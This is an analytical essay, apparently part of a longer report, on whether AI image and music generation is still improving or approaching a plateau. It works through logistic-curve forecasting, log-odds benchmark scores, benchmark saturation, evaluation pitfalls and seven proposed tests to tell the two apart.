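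Mathematics shows how much AI can achieve in a field where results can be checked. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, OpenAI had posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had tried about 4,000. That is a success rate of about 9%, even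 counting partial progress, but in mathematics the failures do little harm if someone can recognise the correct proofs.

Taste has no similar automatic check. A program can count the dice in a picture, but whether a song is moving depends on who is listening. Networks trained to predict people's ratings can stand in for listeners, but they make mistakes, as SongBench did with Suno v6, and a model trained on their scores can pick up their biases. Votes on pictures and songs show that models have still improved a good deal on taste, though they have far less to train on than they do with proofs.

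Some visual tasks are closer to mathematics because a program can check the answers. It can detect whether a generated dot has crossed the wall of a maze, and the 50 puzzles in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests have fixed marking rules. If reasoning by video succeeds, it will probably do so first on tasks like these, well before anyone can automatically check whether a fight scene looks convincing.

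### How much pictures and music should change a forecast

How much a forecaster should adjust depends on what they already know. Suppose someone has followed only pictures and music and, before considering their progress, gives a 50% chance that AI in general will improve rapidly over the next few years. Suppose also that pictures and music would have improved this fast 90% of the time if such general progress were coming, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because data is plentiful and users tolerate flaws. The forecast should then rise to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%.

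For someone who already knows how much language models have improved, progress in image generation adds much less evidence, because the two share many of the same causes. If the chances are then 90% and 85%, the same calculation moves a forecast of 50% to only 51%. These numbers are guesses to show the rough size of the difference. A forecast about coding or scientific research should rest almost entirely on results in those fields.

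Progress in image and music generation is a better guide to similar areas, such as video, game scenery or synthetic voices, where a result mainly has to please someone, than to AI in general. Even in those areas, it is better evidence of how good the output will look and sound than of whether it will be physically accurate, such as whether a poured drink will end up in the glass. Because the link to other kinds of AI is weak, if image models stopped improving next year, that would be little reason to expect the same of AI that writes code or proves theorems.

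## What evidence would separate continued progress from a plateau?

The shape of a graph of past scores can't settle whether image and music generation are reaching a limit, though people often judge by it. Growth towards a nearby limit looks much like growth towards a distant one at first, and any score with a maximum of 100% has to flatten eventually. Better evidence would come from tests whose results should differ depending on whether progress will continue or plateau.

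### Two ceilings, one early curve

The usual formula for growth that speeds up and then slows down is the logistic curve:

$$y(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ is the early growth rate, and $t_0$ is the turning point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and starts to slow down. The table compares two such curves that both start at 1 with $k=1$, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000.

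| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 51.8 |
| 6 | 80.3 | 288 |
| 8 | 96.8 | 749 |

After two years the curves differ by only 6%, which ordinary measurement error could hide. After eight years, one has almost stopped rising and the other is nearly eight times as high.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why this makes forecasting so unreliable. Early data reveal a lot about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling. If growth doesn't slow at all until halfway to the ceiling, even perfect measurements from before that point can't show where the ceiling is. Forecasters who fit such curves anyway tend to put the turning point close to the present. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between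 1985 and 2000, but it kept rising. A paper from July 2020 forecast about 14 million Covid-19 infections worldwide, but there had been at least ten times as many by the following year.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the progress of language models, using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model should complete half the time. The fit to 15 leading models put the curve's turning point at 6 June 2025, less than six months before the newest model in the data. A logistic curve turns at half its ceiling, so the fit implied that time horizons would never exceed twice their June 2025 level.

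The logistic curve matched the past much better than METR's exponential one, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the researchers had chosen their curve to minimise that error, while METR had minimised the error in the logarithm of the time horizon. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and they offered a plateau as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast. So far the plateau looks wrong. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were still getting better quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that this was becoming harder to measure.

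The shape of a progress curve also depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady improvement could therefore look like a burst followed by a slowdown on METR's scale. The choice of statistical method also matters more as models approach the top of a test. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its method, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

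### Scores that can't go above 100%

Suppose an image model gets 80% of prompts right and halves its mistakes every year. Its score goes to 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%. The yearly gain shrinks from 10 points to 2.5, although the share of pictures a user has to throw out still halves every year.

Log-odds correct for much of this. If $p$ is the share of prompts that a model gets right, then

$$\text{log-odds}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

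A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1 and 88% has about 2. Log-odds have no maximum, so they don't have to flatten as a model approaches a perfect score. Elo ratings work the same way, and one unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points.

The table applies this to the human-judged scores from the GenEval audit by Kamath and colleagues. It also includes the same four models' scores for whole prompts on the much harder GenEval 2. All scores are without prompt rewriting.

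| Model | Released | GenEval | Log-odds | GenEval 2 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 | December 2022 | 42.5% | −0.30 | 2.5% | −3.66 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | 56.6% | 0.27 | 4.3% | −3.10 |
| SD 3.5-large | October 2024 | 77.0% | 1.21 | 14.3% | −1.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | August 2025 | 93.1% | 2.60 | 31.0% | −0.80 |

Dividing each gain by the time between releases gives the yearly pace:

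| Period | GenEval, points a year | GenEval, log-odds a year | GenEval 2, points a year | GenEval 2, log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to July 2023 | 24 | 0.97 | 3 | 0.96 |
| July 2023 to October 2024 | 16 | 0.75 | 8 | 1.05 |
| October 2024 to August 2025 | 19 | 1.67 | 20 | 1.19 |

Measured in percentage points, progress seems to have slowed a little after 2023 on the easy test and sped up sharply on the hard one. Measured in log-odds, it averaged about 1.1 a year on both tests, with no slowdown on either.

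Four models are weak evidence of a trend. Stability AI made the first three and Google made the last, so the final step compares two companies as well as two dates. Kamath and colleagues also left out some of the period's strongest models, such as DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o's image generator. SD 2.1's score on the hard test comes from only about ten correct pictures. Equal steps in log-odds also may not be equal steps in ability, especially when a test mixes very easy and very hard prompts.

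Prompt rewriting changes the result more than any of this. With rewritten prompts, FLUX.1-dev, from August 2024, got 29.5% of GenEval 2 prompts entirely right, and Qwen-Image, the best model of August 2025, got 35.8%. That is a gain of only 0.29 in log-odds over a year, about a quarter of the pace without rewriting. Much of that year's apparent progress may therefore have come from newer models handling short prompts better. This is some of the best evidence that progress in what the image models themselves can draw has slowed, though it also compares models from different developers and doesn't cover 2026 releases.

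### When a test stops separating models

Models can have nearly equal scores because they have mastered a test or because they are all stuck. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If they are indistinguishable but far below that level, the benchmark is stagnant, and a better method may raise scores again. Only stagnation suggests that models have hit a limit before mastering the task.

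The best image models have nearly saturated GenEval. On GenOlympiad, open-weight models seem to be stagnating instead. The eleven that Hu and colleagues tested all have strict scores between 1.0% and 3.5%, so the test hardly separates them, even though their scores are far below the maximum.

Akhtar and colleagues measure the crowding at the top with

$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}$$

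where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. A value near 1 means that the top five are very close together. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had a value of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high. Older benchmarks tended to have higher values, though this trend alone wasn't statistically significant, and benchmarks with more questions had lower ones. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

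The study didn't cover images, but its formula gives about 0.70 for GenEval's human scores with rewriting and 0.14 for the image models on GenOlympiad, so GenOlympiad can still separate the leaders. These values depend heavily on the researchers' decision to use the square root of the number of questions, which stops very large benchmarks from dominating. GenEval's 553 prompts therefore count as only about 24. With the full number, GenEval's value falls to almost zero. When the researchers tested this change, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same category, although the ranking stayed much the same.

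Scores can also plateau because the test is flawed. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rejected correct solutions to many of the tasks that models often failed. GenEval's object detector has a similar flaw.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) describes a way to learn more from tests that have become too easy. The researchers took questions that the best earlier models had all answered correctly and looked only at newer models' correct answers. A language model then compared the full working behind these answers, two models at a time, and judged which model was more capable. Using these comparisons to predict how models would do on harder questions gave 5.3 times less squared error than assuming that every new model was as good as the average earlier one.

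Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025. A measure based on older models can therefore miss the kind of breakthrough that would end a plateau.

Votes between pictures may have a similar weakness. Hu and colleagues found that models with high ratings on three voting sites usually did well on GenOlympiad too, which suggests that votes on ordinary prompts partly predict performance on hard ones. The clearest exception was Nano Banana Pro, which reasons before it draws. It had the best GenOlympiad score of any image model but only middling ratings on those sites.

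### Seven tests

The next table lists tests that could separate the two views by the end of 2028. The thresholds are rough, and neither camp has agreed to them. "Hard prompts" means GenOlympiad's strict score or the score on a new test of similar difficulty.

| Test | Reading in late 2026 | If progress continues | If there is a ceiling | Would count against continued progress | Would count against a ceiling |
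|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main image model on hard prompts | 14.9%, up from 5.2% in about 18 months | About 45% | 15–25% | Below 25% | Above 40% |
| Spatial and physical prompts, with rewriting held fixed | 12.5% and 25.0% | Both roughly double | Little change | Neither gains 10 points | Both double |
| Votes for the best image model against the best of a year earlier | 63% after nine months | 60–75% | 50–55% | Below 55% two years running | Above 60% two years running |
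| Training with ten times the computing power | Scaling fits hold up to 10²² FLOPs | Loss of about 0.58 and more correct pictures | Loss above the fit, or no more correct pictures | Loss of 0.59 or more | Loss as predicted and clear gains on hard prompts |
| Whole generated songs against human-made ones, in blind votes | Suno v3.5 won, but with ten-second clips | About even | Listeners prefer human-made songs | Human-made songs get over 70% | Generated songs get at least 45% |
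| Simulated motion outside the training range | Error about 36 times as large as inside it | Newer models narrow the gap | The gap stays | Still over 30 times | Below 5 times |
| Open-weight models on hard prompts | 3.5%, against 23.9% for the best image model | Above 15%, with the leader still improving | Stuck near 5%, or level with a leader that has stopped | Level with a leader still near 24% | Above 24%, with the leader well ahead |

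The 45% in the first row extends the present trend. OpenAI's score rose from log-odds of −2.90 to −1.74 in about 18 months, or 0.77 a year. Two more years at that pace would bring it to −0.20, or 45%. Comparing models in the same price tier matters because a company can also raise its best score by selling a more expensive model. Google's cheaper Flash models rose from 5.5% to 12.4% between Nano Banana and Nano Banana 2. The true gain is probably larger, because Hu and colleagues used the newer model to filter out easy tasks.

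The spatial and physical test best measures the image model itself, because a language model can't easily describe these scenes for it. Without prompt rewriting, OpenAI's four releases scored 1.3%, 10.7%, 10.1% and 18.4% on spatial tasks. On physical tasks they scored 5.1%, 3.2%, 6.1% and 8.1%, a gain of perhaps three pictures overall. Their relaxed scores on physical tasks rose more clearly, from 15.4 to 23.7. Hu and colleagues tested rewriting only with the newest of these models, so nobody yet has a series of scores with rewriting held fixed. Researchers could produce one by saving a single set of rewritten prompts and giving it to every new release.

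Votes should compare models released a fixed time apart, because companies release models more often than they used to. If a developer releases three models in a year and each wins 55% of votes against the one before, the last should win about 65% against the model from the start of the year. Someone who compared only consecutive releases would see very little progress. A single slow year, such as 2024, isn't enough to show a plateau either.

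The scaling test is cheap for a large company, since a run of 10²³ FLOPs costs about $140,000 in computing. It can't locate the floor, but it could show whether the trend breaks. A loss of 0.59 would mean the larger run had achieved less than half the predicted improvement. People would also have to count how many pictures are correct on hard prompts.

For music, the listeners would have to hear whole songs rather than ten-second clips. The human-made songs should come from professionals in the same genre, so that generated songs don't win just because they sound better produced than amateur recordings.

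How well a model predicts motion outside its training range matters most for the claim that video models can learn physical laws, and less for ordinary video. The test also requires researchers to know what videos the model was trained on, which rules out most commercial models. Researchers would have to train larger models on simulated videos, as Kang and colleagues did, but with much more varied motion.

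Open-weight models are harder to interpret, because their catching up with the leaders could mean either that the leaders have stopped improving or that their methods have spread. The time open-weight models take to match a fixed score is more informative. By October 2026, none of those that Hu and colleagues tested had reached the 5.2% that OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 would have scored in spring 2025. Hu and colleagues did not test newer open-weight models, such as Qwen-Image-2.1, so the real delay could be shorter.

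### How a good test goes bad

Once a test is public, developers can train on its prompts or on others like them. The score then rises even if the model has learned little else. Researchers can check for this by changing the details of the prompts. If a model can draw 23 dice that add up to 131, it should do about as well with 19 dice that add up to 74. Researchers should also run the old models on the new prompts, in case these are easier. That requires companies to keep their old models available, which Suno, for one, doesn't plan to do.

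Automatic judges also become less reliable over time. Kamath and colleagues tested three vision-language models that Alibaba had released between August 2024 and September 2025. When the task was to decide whether a whole picture matched its prompt, each judge's verdicts agreed well with people's for image models older than the judge, but less well for newer ones. The decline was smaller when the judge checked one element at a time, such as the number of pigs and then their colour, but they warn that the same problem could appear with this method over a longer period. The safest approach is to save all the pictures, so that each new judge can mark the old ones again, and to have people check a sample every time.

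Choosing prompts because models fail them creates a different error. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 1,000 prompts right, and researchers keep only the 500 or so that it fails. Its score on the new test is 0%, but if it tries the same prompts again, it will get about half of them right. This looks like progress even though the model hasn't changed. Rerunning the models used to choose the prompts on the final set removes this element of luck, but it doesn't make the prompts typical.

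Hard tests can also make progress look slower than it is. Researchers write a new test when models have mastered the last one, so someone who reads only the latest paper each year will always see models failing most of the prompts. Seeing the improvement requires following scores on the same test for several years.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Sceptics have done badly with public forecasts about generated pictures. For example, Astral Codex Ten won a 2022 bet against them, although the terms were generous. Optimists have been wrong about timing. In late 2025, Wang expected some weaknesses to disappear soon, but they were still there a year later.

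Simple extrapolation has both overestimated and underestimated progress in image generation. On Artificial Analysis's image board, the top rating rose by 326 points in 2023. Another gain of that size would have taken it to 1,200 by the end of 2024, but it reached only 915. Repeating 2024's smaller gain would have taken it to 956 by the end of 2025, but it reached 1,105. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of extrapolation, which assumes that a trend will continue and so can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

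Forecasts about software have lately been too cautious. The blog Planned Obsolescence published predictions for 2026 on January 14, and within weeks its author considered those for software engineering much too conservative. This is a reason to be wary of confident claims that AI in general is reaching a plateau, but it is little evidence about image generation, which has a different record.

A new bet on generated pictures could be much more precise than the one from 2022. For example, it could be on whether OpenAI's main image model will get at least 40% of a fresh set of GenOlympiad-style prompts entirely right by September 2028. Each image model would get one try per prompt, people would judge the pictures, and the same language model would rewrite the prompts for the old and new image models. An independent group would have to write the prompts now and keep them private until then.
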